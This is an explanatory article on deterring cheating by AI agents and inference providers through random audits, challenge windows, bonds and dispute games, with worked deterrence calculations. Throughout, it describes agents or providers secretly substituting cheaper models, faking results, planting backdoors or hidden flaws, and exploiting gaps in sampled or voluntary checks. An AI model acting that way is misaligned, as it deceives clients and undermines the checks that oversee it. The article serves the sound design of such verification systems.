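# Random Audits and Challenge Windows as Deterrents in Optimistic Verification of AI Agents' Work

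## What is optimistic verification, and where do audits and challenge windows fit?

Optimistic verification is a way to buy work from a party the buyer has no particular reason to trust. The buyer accepts a submitted result by default, holds back payment for a fixed period, and checks the result only if a random audit selects it or somebody disputes it before that period ends. "Optimistic" refers to this default acceptance. Workers deposit money in advance and lose it if a check exposes a false result, so cheating should lose them money on average even when most results go unchecked.

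Optimistic verification was developed on blockchains. In the last few years developers have applied it to AI inference (running a trained model on an input), training runs, and the work of agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Results are selected at random for compulsory audits. Someone may also choose to examine a result and challenge it, hoping to earn a reward by proving it false. The challenge window is the period in which an audit or a challenge can still cost the worker money.

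### Why agents' work is hard to check

A client who calls a model over the internet sees only the output. As Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAO*, the client can't see whether the provider saved money by running a smaller model than it advertised, or the same model at lower numerical precision. The obvious check is to run the advertised model on the same input and compare the outputs, but this takes about as much computation as the original run. TAO, their protocol for verifying neural-network outputs, therefore assumes that anyone who disputes a result has hardware comparable to the worker's. Comparing outputs is also difficult because graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, so an honest second run can give a slightly different output even on the same chip. A checker has to either force exact reproducibility or decide how large a difference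 to tolerate.

Open-ended work has no reference output. Two competent agents will fix the same bug in different ways, and a test suite catches only the failures its author thought of. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for agent-to-agent commerce, separates objective tasks, which have a checkable acceptance condition, from subjective ones, which need judgement. A good deal of code involves both, since a patch can be tested objectively but deciding whether it is sound engineering takes judgement. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes optimistic verification for agent work in general, including code contributions, but only for tasks whose errors somebody can demonstrate at tolerable cost. The same restriction applies to all optimistic verification, because a worker risks no penalty for a false result that nobody can show to be false.

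### The life of a claim

Suppose a client wants a named open-weight model to label a batch of documents and will pay $10 for it. The client posts the task with its acceptance condition and puts the $10 in escrow. A worker takes the job and locks a bond, say $50, which it can lose. "Worker" here means whoever bears the penalty, either an agent with its own account or the person or firm operating the agent. A coordinator holds both sums and tracks the deadlines. On a blockchain, the coordinator is a smart contract, a program that the network executes, but Yao and colleagues note that a trusted central service could do the same job.

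The worker then submits a claim, which consists of the result and an assertion that it did the work as agreed. It also submits a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the underlying data. In TAO, the hash covers the model's weights and structure, the input, the output, and details such as the type of device and the length of the challenge window. Once the hash is on record, the worker cannot swap in a better answer after learning that its work will be checked.

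The system waits until this point to choose at random which claims to audit, because a worker who knew in advance could do those honestly and fake the rest. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a payment and audit scheme for long-lived personal agents, randomizes audits for this reason and treats a predictable audit as equivalent to no audit. If a claim is selected, an auditor re-runs or inspects some or all of the work. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying training runs, a committee checks a sample of intervals from the run, and the provider loses its reward and some or all of its deposit if any sampled interval fails.

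Meanwhile, the challenge window is open, and anyone may fetch the claim, redo the work and file a dispute as a challenger. Challengers usually post a deposit, which discourages frivolous disputes. If the window closes without a dispute or a failed audit, the claim reaches finality. The coordinator then pays the $10 and returns the bond, and nobody can reopen the matter. An audit therefore has to finish, or at least turn into a dispute, before the window closes, while there is still a bond or withheld pay to take.

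A dispute freezes the bond and goes to a judge, whose form varies considerably between designs. In *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service for reproducible inference, the judge is a committee whose members are sampled in proportion to their stakes. Each member re-runs the inference, and a supermajority, such as two thirds, decides whether the output matches byte for byte. Operator gives the dispute to one or more bonded verifiers, who read the evidence and rule. Their ruling opens a new window in which someone can challenge the verifiers.

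If the verdict is "false", the coordinator slashes the worker's bond, taking some or all of it, and the worker also loses its pay. Part of the slashed money normally goes to the people who did the checking. *OVIG* requires the slash to be at least as large as the committee's fee, and the fee to cover the committee's costs. If the worker wins, it gets paid, and a challenger who posted a deposit loses it.

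Some audits cannot punish anyone directly. In EigenAI's "light audits", a few randomly chosen nodes re-run a published inference, but only a full challenge can slash anybody. A failed light audit presumably hurts the worker only if somebody then files a challenge, whereas an audit with slashing power needs no volunteer to follow it up.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

It would be expensive for a judge to repeat a whole computation, and impossible on a blockchain. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute game for machine learning that avoids this. The worker and the challenger each run the same program from the same starting state and record the intermediate states. If they disagree on the final state, the challenger names the state it reached at the midpoint. If the worker agrees with that state, the error lies in the second half; if not, it lies in the first. They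 keep halving the disputed section until one step remains, which takes 20 rounds for a computation of a million steps and 30 for a billion. The smart contract then executes that step itself to determine who was right. A party that fails to answer in time loses, so stalling does not help.

Neural networks need some adjustment to fit this scheme. The contract's virtual machine in opML can address at most 4 gigabytes of memory, while a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 26. opML therefore plays the game twice, first over the network's large operations, which both sides can compute on ordinary fast hardware, and then over the machine instructions inside the one disputed operation. To get identical results on different machines, it uses fixed-point arithmetic and software that standardizes rounding, which slightly reduces accuracy. TAO keeps the normal hardware arithmetic, stops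 at a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and checks whether the discrepancy exceeds what rounding could explain. It also splits the computation into more than two parts per round. With eight parts, a graph of 4,096 operations needs four rounds.

The dispute game lets a judge settle a dispute with little computation, but a challenger must still redo the entire computation to learn whether there is anything to dispute. Conway and colleagues prove that a single honest challenger is enough to defeat a false claim, provided that one checks. It is doubtful that anyone will, because checking becomes unprofitable once cheating is rare, which makes cheating profitable again. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma. The game also doesn't extend to open-ended work. A literature review has no sequence of machine states to bisect, which is why Operator needs verifiers who weigh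 evidence.

### Other ways to check

Checking every claim by re-running it doubles the computing bill. Replication, in which several workers do the same task and the majority answer is accepted, multiplies the bill by the number of workers. Both methods add this expense even when no one is cheating.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic certificate that a stated computation took place, which a client can verify without repeating the work. It gives the strongest assurance of any method here and needs no challengers, bonds or waiting period, but it is slow to produce. The Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* cites a published figure of 388 seconds to prove one query to Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, and 2.36 seconds to verify the proof. TAO, by comparison, added about 0.3% to the running time of the similarly sized Qwen3-8B when nobody disputed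 the result. Sun and colleagues also stress that proof of execution establishes that the work is acceptable only if the proved statement includes the acceptance condition. For example, a proof that the agreed model wrote a patch does not show that the patch works.

Trusted hardware instead runs the program in a sealed area of the chip, which signs a statement of what it ran. Yao and colleagues, who are arguing for their own alternative, object that this shifts trust to a single chip vendor, invites attacks that read secrets from the chip's physical behaviour, and slows down large models. Some designers combine the methods, as in EigenAI, where committee members re-run disputed inferences inside such sealed areas.

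A middle way between proving everything and re-running a sample of claims is, in effect, a random audit inside a single claim. The Arbitrum Foundation describes such a scheme from a March 2026 paper by Offchain Labs, the company that built Arbitrum. For each query, the server commits to the model's internal values, and the client picks a random path back through the model and checks only the values along it. The Foundation, whose article promotes its own network, reports that making such a proof takes milliseconds. The check has only some probability of catching a substituted model, so it needs a real penalty to work as a deterrent.

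Optimistic verification takes little work when everyone behaves, and it can be used for any question a judge is competent to answer. But the worker has to wait to be paid, and the client relies on incentives instead of the mathematical certainty a zero-knowledge proof would give.

### From volunteer computing to agent payments

The practice of deterring false work by checking a little of it is older than blockchains. Volunteer computing projects sent scientific calculations to strangers' home computers, and some of the strangers returned wrong results. In *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems*, Luis Sarmenta (2002) proposed spot checks, in which the server occasionally hands out a job whose answer it already knows and discards the results of anyone who gets that job wrong. Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, hid precomputed answers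 in the work so that a participant who skipped part of it would probably miss some. TrueBit, presented in *A Scalable Verification Solution for Blockchains* by Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), brought deposits and the dispute game to Ethereum. It also brought planted errors, which are deliberately false claims that test whether the checkers are working. Arbitrum and Optimism then built rollups on the same principle. A rollup executes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts only the outcome, which stands unless someone disputes it, typically within about seven days. Conway and colleagues took Arbitrum and Optimism as their precedents for opML.

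Two draft standards, one from 2025 on identity and trust and one from 2026 on payment, provide some of the infrastructure around optimistic verification for agents that do business with strangers. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed shared registers of agents' identities, reputations and validations. (An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, is a proposed common interface.) A later text of *ERC-8004* lets validators who have staked money re-run a job and record a score, but it leaves incentives and slashing to the protocol the validators use. The identity and reputation registers went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no confirmed deployment of the validation register on the main networks up to 13 May, and found that most of the roughly 170,000 registered agents were placeholders. Crapis,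 Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, define an escrow in which a single evaluator decides whether the worker gets paid. If the evaluator doesn't respond before the job expires, the client gets the money back, whereas optimistic verification would accept the work by default. The standard doesn't require a bond. When Sun and colleagues ran this escrow through constructed cases, an evaluator acting on its own authority released payment for all 12 non-conforming submissions, while a contract that tested the acceptance condition blocked all 12. These cases show what the escrow permits, but they don't measure how often evaluators misbehave. The evaluator may itself be a contract, so a developer could build a challenge window into it.

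### A running example

In the $10 labelling task, honest work costs the worker $4 in computing, leaving a profit of $6. Running a much smaller model and passing off its output as honest work costs $1, leaving $9 if nobody notices, so one undetected false claim gains the worker an extra $3. A worker who is caught loses the $50 bond and the $10 pay, $60 in total, which turns the $9 profit into a $51 loss. The $60 excludes the $1 spent on faking because the worker spends it whether or not they are caught.

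An audit costs $4, the same as honest work, because the auditor re-runs the job. Audits catch an assumed 90% of the false claims they check and miss the rest, for instance when the fake labels happen to match the auditor's. The rate could easily be much lower for a code patch or a research summary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | Cheating gain: what a worker gains from one undetected false claim, compared with honest work | $3 |
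| L | Loss if caught: everything the worker forfeits on detection, including bond and withheld pay | $60 |
| | Cost of one audit | $4 |
| d | Detection rate: probability that the audit of a false claim ends in a verdict of "false" | 0.9 |
| f | False-flag rate: probability that the audit of an honest claim ends in a verdict of "false" | open; needs estimating |
| q | Challenge probability: probability that voluntary challengers expose a false claim before the window closes | open; needs estimating |
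| p | Audit rate: probability that the draw selects a claim for a compulsory check | open; the designer's choice |
| W | Challenge window: period after submission in which anyone can dispute the claim and the coordinator withholds payment | open; the designer's choice |

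## How likely must detection be before cheating stops paying?

In the labelling example, honest work earns $6, while faking earns $9 if nobody notices and $60 less if an audit exposes it. With an audit rate of p and a detection rate of d, faking earns 9 − 60pd dollars on average. Honest work pays at least as well when 6 ≥ 9 − 60pd, so pd must be at least 5%. If d is 0.9, the audit rate must be at least 5.6%, or about one claim in 18.

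The same comparison works for any job. Let R be the pay and c the cost of honest work. An honest worker makes R − c. A cheat makes R − c + g − pdL, because it gains g whatever happens and forfeits L with probability pd. Honest work is at least as good when

p × d × L ≥ g

This condition is the deterrence inequality. It assumes that audits never condemn honest work, an assumption we will have to drop later. Voluntary challengers would raise the chance of exposure (Yao and colleagues roughly add the challenge rate to the audit rate), but the figures below use q = 0.

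The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In the essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from using their time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker used expected utility, which allows for people who like or dislike risk. For a worker who cares only about average earnings, his condition reduces to the inequality above.

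Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, applied the idea to a "boss" who hands out computing jobs to strangers and fines those who return wrong answers. They thought it unrealistic to model what honest work costs each contractor, so they looked for a fine that deters cheating whatever that cost is. If the boss catches a cheating contractor with probability P, a fine of at least (1 − P)/P times the reward leaves the contractor no profit on average, even if cheating costs nothing. Here the fine is the $50 bond, five times the $10 reward, so P must be at least one sixth, which requires an audit rate of at least 18.5%.

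*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which proposes a market for inference on privately owned graphics cards, counts the whole price of a job as the gain from cheating. This is a cautious assumption, because honest work is profitable only if it costs less than it pays, so cheating can't save more than the price. With g at $10, the inequality again gives 18.5%. A designer who knows only the price should start from that figure, because the lower figure of 5.6% is right only if the designer knows that faking saves $3.

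Belenkiy and colleagues also considered having contractors check one another. The boss gives the same job to two contractors and re-runs it only if their answers differ. This fails if each expects the other to submit the same lazy guess, since the guesses match and both get paid. They therefore propose paying a bounty to a contractor who gives the right answer when the other is wrong. The bounty must be at least the reward divided by the probability that the lazy guess is wrong. If guessing is right 80% of the time, the bounty on a $10 job must be at least $50, an amount the other contractor's bond would just cover.

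### What moves the break-even rate

Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum audit rate of g/(dL). Doubling the gain from cheating doubles this minimum, as does halving either the detection rate or the loss if caught. For the labelling worker, the minimum rises from 5.6% to 33.3% if it posts no bond and risks only its $10 pay, and falls to 2.8% if it posts a $110 bond. *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing* (2021) uses this tradeoff in its payment rule, so a server that posts a larger deposit faces fewer audits and earns a higher wage.

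An audit rate can't exceed 100%, so no rate is high enough when g is greater than d × L. If the client pays in advance and takes a bond of only $3, a cheat saves $3 and loses $2.70 on average, even when the system audits every claim. Lin and Zhang face this limit with new workers, who have no unpaid earnings to lose. Lin and Zhang always audit a newcomer's first job, but one fake in ten passes, so they still need a bond of about 11% of the price, or $1.11 on a $10 job.

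The detection rate also depends on how the worker cheats. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, puts the chance of detecting manipulated timing at about zero under its lightest level of verification, 0.67 under the next, and at least 0.9 under the strictest. It then averages over the kinds of attack to set the stake. But a worker out for profit will pick whichever method auditors are worst at spotting, so the chance of catching that worker is lower than the average. If that method has a detection rate of 0.33, the labelling job needs an audit rate of 15.2%, and if its detection rate is zero, audits don't deter it at all.

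### Gains from outside the job

A lazy worker saves the $3 it would have spent on computing. A worker with a stake in the answer may gain far more, for instance if the labels feed a trading system in which it holds a position, or if its code patch hides a flaw it means to exploit. Lin and Zhang's ceiling on the gain doesn't hold for such a worker, because their model includes only the job's own costs and pay.

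In *OVIG*'s payoff formula, a provider that cuts corners on a training run keeps what it saved on computing, but collects any private value from the deviation only if the result becomes final. A worker with an outside gain of V dollars on the same terms loses V if caught, so g rises to 3 + V and L to 60 + V. Deterrence is weaker if the worker keeps V even when caught. For example, a trading system may act on the labels within seconds, and the worker then keeps V even if an audit exposes the cheating the next day. In that case g still rises to 3 + V, but L stays at $60.

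| Outside gain | Audit rate needed if exposure cancels the gain | Audit rate needed if the worker keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| $20 | 31.9% | 42.6% |
| $50 | 53.5% | 98.1% |
| $200 | 86.8% | No rate is enough |
| $1,000 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

Auditing every claim deters outside gains of up to $51 if the worker keeps them after being caught, and up to $510 if being caught cancels them. Keeping the result out of use until the check is over therefore lets the same bond deter gains ten times as large. Withholding payment doesn't have this effect, because the client may already be using the work.

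*EigenAI* makes a stronger claim. It gives the expected gain from cheating as (1 − π)G − πS, where π is the probability of a challenge, G the gain and S the slashed stake, and concludes that this is negative for any reasonable π. But it is negative only if π exceeds G/(G + S), which is one half when the gain equals the stake and 91% when the gain is ten times the stake. A seller of inference usually doesn't know what its customers will do with the answers, so it probably can't put an upper limit on G.

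### Workers with little to lose

A worker can lose only what it has, which limits how far raising the bond can deter cheating. Economists call this limited liability. Belenkiy and colleagues deal with it by denying jobs to contractors whose credit wouldn't cover the fine. They recognize that this also shuts out honest contractors without savings, so they try to keep fines low relative to rewards.

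*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies the case without fines. A provider promises an expensive model but may secretly use a cheap one, and the client can only decide how much to pay for what it observes. The paper uses agent leaderboard figures for two older Claude models. Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of $27.03, and 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at $8.05. Switching to Sonnet saves the provider $18.98 and lowers its chance of success by only 11 percentage points. If the client pays only for success, switching reduces the provider's expected income by 11% of that payment. This loss must be at least $18.98 to deter switching, so the client must pay about $173 per success. An honest provider would then collect $105 on average for work that cost it $27.

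Even that fails if the client leaves after the first success, as someone trying to prove a single theorem might. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses, but it would spend about $16 on average to reach a success with the cheap model and $44 with the expensive one. Velasevic and colleagues instead tie the payment to a running statistical test of which model the results fit better. The test is designed to remain valid whenever the client stops.

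How well a penalty deters cheating also depends on the worker's attitude to risk. A 5% chance of losing $60 and a 50% chance of losing $6 both cost $3 on average, so they deter a risk-neutral worker equally. Becker showed that the rare large loss is the stronger deterrent for people who dislike risk, and the frequent small loss for people who enjoy it. He cited studies of seven US felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment, and inferred that offenders tend to enjoy risk.

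This probably doesn't carry over to the operators of AI agents. A firm that runs thousands of small jobs can treat each $60 loss as a cost of business because its gains and losses average out, so risk neutrality is probably a fair approximation. A small operator may be easier to deter. If it owns $100 in all and feels each loss in proportion to its remaining wealth (logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion), an audit rate of 3.9% is enough to deter it, compared with 5.6% for the firm. The system usually can't distinguish the two, so the higher rate is safer.

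### Checking part of a claim

An audit so far has meant redoing a whole job. The auditor could also redo a small part of every job. Suppose the worker has committed to its results step by step and did a share ρ of the steps honestly, and the auditor checks s steps at random. Each check lands on an honest step with probability ρ, so the fake passes with probability of about ρ^s. (The true figure is slightly lower if the auditor never picks the same step twice.)

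Suppose the labelling job has 100 batches, each costing 4 cents to redo. The worker fakes 20 of them and the auditor checks five. If the auditor recognizes any false batch it looks at, the fakes go undetected with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, so 20 cents of checking catches the worker about two times in three. Under the same assumption, spending an average of 20 cents per job on whole-job audits would pay for auditing one job in 20, and so would catch the worker 5% of the time. The worker forfeits $60 whether the auditor finds one false batch or all 20, so most of a whole-job audit goes into finding errors that don't increase the penalty.

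Checking one batch per job would be enough to deter faking here. A worker who fakes a tenth of the batches saves 30 cents but has a one in ten chance of losing $60, an expected loss of $6. The expected loss is 20 times the saving whatever share it fakes. In practice the margin would be smaller, because a cheap model gets many labels right and a single batch gives the auditor less evidence.

Sampling loses its advantage when the worker needs only one false step. If the worker alters one batch in 100 to influence a trade, five random checks have a 5% chance of finding it, the same as whole-job audits on the same budget. To have a 90% chance, the auditor would have to redo 90 batches. Sampling is therefore a cheap defence against corner-cutting, where the worker saves more by faking more of the work, but it protects poorly against targeted sabotage.

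Proof-of-learning schemes, which produce evidence that someone carried out a training run, depend on this kind of sampling. An early scheme re-ran the steps with the largest changes to the model's weights, but researchers then showed that an attacker could forge a record that passed this predictable check. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead have the verifier check stages chosen at random. The trainer publishes a hash of the weights after every stage. The verifier picks a few stages, asks for the weights at the start and end of each, retrains from the start and checks whether the result matches the end weights. The protocol fixes the random seeds in advance so that an honest run can be reproduced.

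Zhao and colleagues require only that a trainer earn strictly more by training every stage honestly than by training any smaller share, without trying to catch every deviation. If the trainer deposits nothing, the amount of retraining needed to verify the run grows with the logarithm of the run's length. If the deposit is about as large as the reward, a fixed amount of retraining is enough for a run of any length. They note that an infinite penalty would make the problem trivial but would also require an infinite deposit.

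In their setting, trainers may race for the reward, so skipping stages saves computation and also improves a trainer's chance of finishing first. Their model counts both gains. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) object in *SEDULity* that the race encourages cheating and wastes the losers' work. Their design removes the gain from finishing first by giving each participant a chance of a reward for training its own part of a task.

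OVIG checks a fixed fraction of a training run's intervals, chosen at random. These checks added 14.3% to the computing needed for unverified training and caught every attack tested, so the main uncertainty is whether the sample includes a tampered interval. If a provider could plant a backdoor worth $1,000 within one interval of a $1,000 job, and 5% of intervals were checked, OVIG's formula would require a deposit of about $20,000 at the 0.5% false-rejection rate it assumes.

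### Why eventual capture is not enough

A worker who makes k false claims is exposed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pd)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows. The Arbitrum Foundation uses this to argue that a spot check's power to detect cheating "compounds across repeated queries" and, together with a real penalty, is enough to deter rational cheats.

Compounding doesn't make cheating unprofitable, though. If the system audits 2% of labelling claims, the chance of exposure is 1.8% per false claim and 97% over 200 of them. But each false claim gains $3 and costs $1.08 in expected losses. On average, the worker makes 56 false claims, counting the one that is caught, and gains $167 before it forfeits $60. That leaves it $107 ahead of an honest worker who did the same jobs. At the break-even rate, the average is 20 false claims, and the $60 they gain equals the loss.

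In their proof, Lin and Zhang subtract the expected forfeit from the gain on each false claim, weight the difference by the probability that the worker is still uncaught and chooses to cheat, and add up the results. No pattern of cheating can have a positive expected profit if the difference is never positive for a single claim. If the difference is positive for every claim, each additional false claim raises the worker's expected profit, even if the worker is almost certain to be caught eventually.

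Audits deter repeated cheating only if the penalty grows as the cheating continues. In Lin and Zhang's market, a worker who fails an audit loses its bond and all of its unsettled pay, including pay for other jobs, but keeps any pay the coordinator has already released. A 2% audit rate would then deter the labelling worker once it had $167 at stake, which the $50 bond and unsettled pay from 12 jobs would cover.

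## Why are voluntary challengers not enough, and what do random audits add?

The labelling worker stops gaining from fakes once the chance of exposure reaches 5%. An open challenge window allows that much checking but doesn't guarantee it. A challenger spends $4 to re-run the job and recovers it only if the claim is false.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) describes a rule for rollups that gives half of a slashed bond to the successful challenger and destroys the rest. If the coordinator uses this rule, the reward in the labelling example is $25. A check then earns $5 on average if one claim in five is false, which covers its cost, but only $2.50 if one in ten is false, which does not. Challengers therefore drop out as cheating becomes rare, which makes cheating profitable again.

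### The game between worker and challenger

Conway and colleagues model this verifier's dilemma as a game. The worker decides whether to cheat, and the challenger, without knowing what the worker did, decides whether to check. In the model, a check always exposes a false claim. The figures below keep this assumption unless they include a detection rate.

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the challenger always checked, the worker would never cheat, and the challenger would save money by stopping. The worker would then always cheat, which would make checking profitable again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with a probability that leaves the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

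Let C be the cost of a check, R the reward for exposing a false claim, and H the harm the challenger suffers if a false claim gets through. If the worker cheats with probability x, checking earns xR − C on average and not checking earns −xH. These are equal when

x = C / (R + H)

The worker gains g by cheating and loses L if the challenger checks, so the worker is indifferent between cheating and honest work when the challenger checks with probability g/L. In the notation of *opML* this is (B + C)/(B + S), where B is the payoff from an undetected cheat and S is the worker's stake. The proof derives this expression, but the theorem above it misprints it as (B + C)/(R + S). For the labelling job, the correct formula gives 5% and the printed one gives about 3.5%, a rate at which cheating is profitable.

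A stranger who checks the labels loses nothing if they are false, so H is zero and x, the share of claims the worker fakes in equilibrium, is 4/25, or 16%. The challenger checks one claim in 20, so 15.2% of all claims are false and go through. A worker who fakes slightly less than 16% is even safer, because a rational challenger then never checks.

Some people have reasons to check besides the reward. Landis mentions frequent users of a rollup, who run the checking software to be sure of their own transactions. A client who would lose $20 by relying on false labels has an H of $20, which lowers the equilibrium rate of fakes, but only to 8.9%.

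Landis also allows challengers to file a dispute without checking first. In the worked example, a cheating worker can steal 24 times its stake, and a check costs 1/24 of the stake. Landis reports an equilibrium in which the worker is honest about 70% of the time. However, the calculation sets the challenger's average payoff to zero without making its options pay equally. Against such a worker, the challenger would do better to check every claim. When the options do pay equally, the challenger checks 96% of claims and never disputes without checking, while the worker cheats on one claim in 12. Landis's main conclusion still holds, because always working honestly is not an equilibrium.

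### Why a larger bond can reduce checking

The worker's loss L does not appear in the formula for x, so a heavier penalty does not reduce the fraud rate. If L doubles from $60 to $120 and the reward stays at $25, the worker still fakes 16% of claims. The challenger checks half as often, because a check rate of 2.5% is now enough to make the worker indifferent.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about policing in 1989. In his model, heavier penalties lead the police to enforce the law less often and don't change how often people break it. He thought analysts who expected otherwise mistook an opponent who reacts for a fixed natural risk. Critics replied that the result depends on police and offenders choosing at the same time, whereas a police force can often set its patrols first and let offenders respond. The result also requires that the police gain nothing from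 a patrol that finds no crime. Volunteer challengers fit that assumption well, because they earn nothing from checking an honest claim.

In most optimistic systems, though, the challenger's reward comes out of the worker's bond, so a larger bond means a larger reward. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) studies this case, with the whole bond going to the challenger. A larger bond then reduces both cheating and checking, so undetected fraud can rise or fall. In the paper's example, a successful cheat can steal $1 billion, the cheat's bond is $1 million, a checker who misses the fraud loses $100,000, and a check costs $1. Raising the bond to $10 million cuts attempted fraud by 89%, but by the paper's formula it increases undetected fraud by about 8%, because checking falls even faster.

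The result is less perverse for the labelling job. With a bond of $110, half of it paid as the reward, fakes fall from 16% of claims to 7.3%. A designer who relies on volunteers can therefore reduce fraud, but not eliminate it, by raising both the bond and the challenger's share.

### Why more challengers don't help

Conway and colleagues argue that a system needing only one honest checker becomes very safe as more checkers join. If each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one isn't. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that every checker who isn't malicious checks every claim.

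When checking is voluntary, each challenger checks less as others join. Mamageishvili and Felten show that, in equilibrium, the chance of at least one check is the same however many challengers there are. Ten challengers watching the labelling job would each check about 0.5% of claims, for the same combined 5%. Cheating rises with the number of challengers because they share the reward. In the billion-dollar example, going from one challenger to 12 raises the rate of false claims almost sixfold, from 0.9 to 5.3 per million. (The paper's text gives the rate of undetected fraud with 12 challengers as about 3.4 per million, but its table implies about 5 per billion.) They recommend having as few challengers as possible, with a few spares in case some go offline.

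They also consider challengers who post no deposit and step in only if the regular checkers miss something. With one regular checker and one such outsider, the outsider never checks, because the regular checker finds most of the fraud and what remains isn't worth the outsider's time.

### Committing to an audit rate

Random audits avoid the dilemma because the system fixes their rate in advance and pays for them whether or not they find anything. The rate doesn't fall when the worker behaves well, so if it is above the break-even point, the worker's best response is never to cheat. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game, and the inspector's ability to announce a rate and keep to it is called commitment.

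Landis considers having a smart contract check each claim with probability p. If a cheater stands to gain z and lose a stake of s, honesty is the better choice when p exceeds z/(z + s). This is the deterrence inequality in different symbols. When z is 24 times s, p must be above 96%, and Landis notes that this saves little compared with checking every claim.

The 96% is also the rate at which a volunteer checks in the corrected version of Landis's game. The volunteer and the contract involve almost the same amount of work, yet one claim in 12 is false under the volunteer and none are under the contract. In the labelling job, likewise, the worker fakes 16% of claims when a volunteer checks 5% of them, but none when an auditor is committed to checking slightly more than 5%. Unlike the auditor, the volunteer needs some fraud to continue in order to be paid.

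Commitment to audits also makes a heavy penalty useful again. With a detection rate of 90%, auditing labelling claims at the break-even rate of 5.6% costs 22 cents per claim. A $110 bond halves both the audit rate and the cost per claim, and cheating does not return as long as the system carries out the audits.

An operator who sees months of clean results will be tempted to cut the audit budget, and a worker who suspects this will start to cheat. A public random draw, with the audit fees already in escrow, makes such a cut visible. Auditors may also approve claims without checking them. *TAO*, by Yao and colleagues, pays committee members from users' fees when they rule a claim clean, so their pay doesn't depend on finding fraud, but a member who ruled "clean" without looking would also be paid. Landis points out that any nodes hired to do random checks would likewise need their own incentives.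 Random audits still reduce the problem, because the system has to supervise the checking of only 5.6% of claims instead of all of them.

### Adding audits and challenges together

TAO uses both kinds of check. A claim faces a random audit with probability φ or a voluntary challenge with probability φ_ch, and never both. If checks miss a share ε₁ of false claims, the chance of detection is

(φ + φ_ch)(1 − ε₁)

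With ε₁ at 0.1%, a combined rate of 5% gives a detection chance of 4.995%. Yao and colleagues use 5% as a representative target.

The slashed amount must then meet three conditions. To deter a worker from running a cheaper model, it must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the detection chance and ε₂, the chance that an honest claim is wrongly condemned. (ε₂ must be the chance per claim submitted, not per claim checked, because the formula applies it to every honest claim.) To make a successful challenge worthwhile, the challenger's share of the slash must exceed the cost of the challenge, with an allowance for missed fraud. The committee's share must exceed its members' combined costs.

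For the labelling job, suppose the combined rate is 5%, nobody makes errors, a committee of three re-runs the job, and the challenger and the committee each get half of the slash. The three formulas then give minimums of $60, $8 and $24, so the slash must be more than $60. The first formula ignores withheld pay. If we include the $10 in pay that the worker also forfeits, losing the $50 bond would bring the worker's total loss to $60, which is exactly break-even.

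TAO treats deliberate manipulation of the output separately. Yao and colleagues assume that getting an altered result past the checks costs a worker far more than the job pays, and conclude that it can't be profitable. Their payoff formula for such a worker includes only the pay and the cost, so it leaves out anything the worker gains from the altered result itself, such as a $1,000 profit.

A more basic problem with the $8 figure is that it assumes the claim is false, while a challenger has to pay for the check before finding out. If 1% of claims are false, the slash must be above $800 for checking to be profitable on average, and if none are, no slash is large enough. TAO guarantees a profit to a challenger who already knows where the fraud is, so it doesn't resolve the verifier's dilemma.

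For the same reason, the designer can't treat φ_ch as a constant and add it to the audit rate. Suppose the designer expects volunteers to check 3% of labelling claims and sets audits at 2%. If this deters cheating, the volunteers find nothing and leave, exposure drops to 2%, and cheating becomes profitable again. The volunteers return only when about one claim in six is false. The table gives the equilibrium for several audit rates, assuming that draws are independent and that volunteers earn no reward for a false claim that an audit also catches.

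| Audit rate | Claims a volunteer checks | Chance that a false claim is exposed | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5% | 16.0% |
| 2% | 3.1% | 5% | 16.3% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 5% | 16.7% |
| 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Below the break-even rate, audits replace volunteers and slightly increase fraud, because they take some of the volunteers' rewards. Above that rate, fraud and volunteering both disappear. Real workers and challengers won't follow the model this exactly, but setting the audit rate a little too low and trusting volunteers to make up the difference is a serious mistake.

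If volunteers do check for reasons of their own, the two channels should be combined as

1 − (1 − pd)(1 − q)

If audits and challengers work independently, the chance that at least one exposes a false claim is slightly less than the sum of their separate rates when those rates are low. If each exposes 5% of false claims, together they expose 9.75%, compared with a sum of 10%. The gap grows at higher rates. If each exposes 50%, together they expose 75%, compared with a sum of 100%. TAO adds the two rates, which is right only if challengers never check a claim that an audit also covers, so the coordinator must assign them separate claims.

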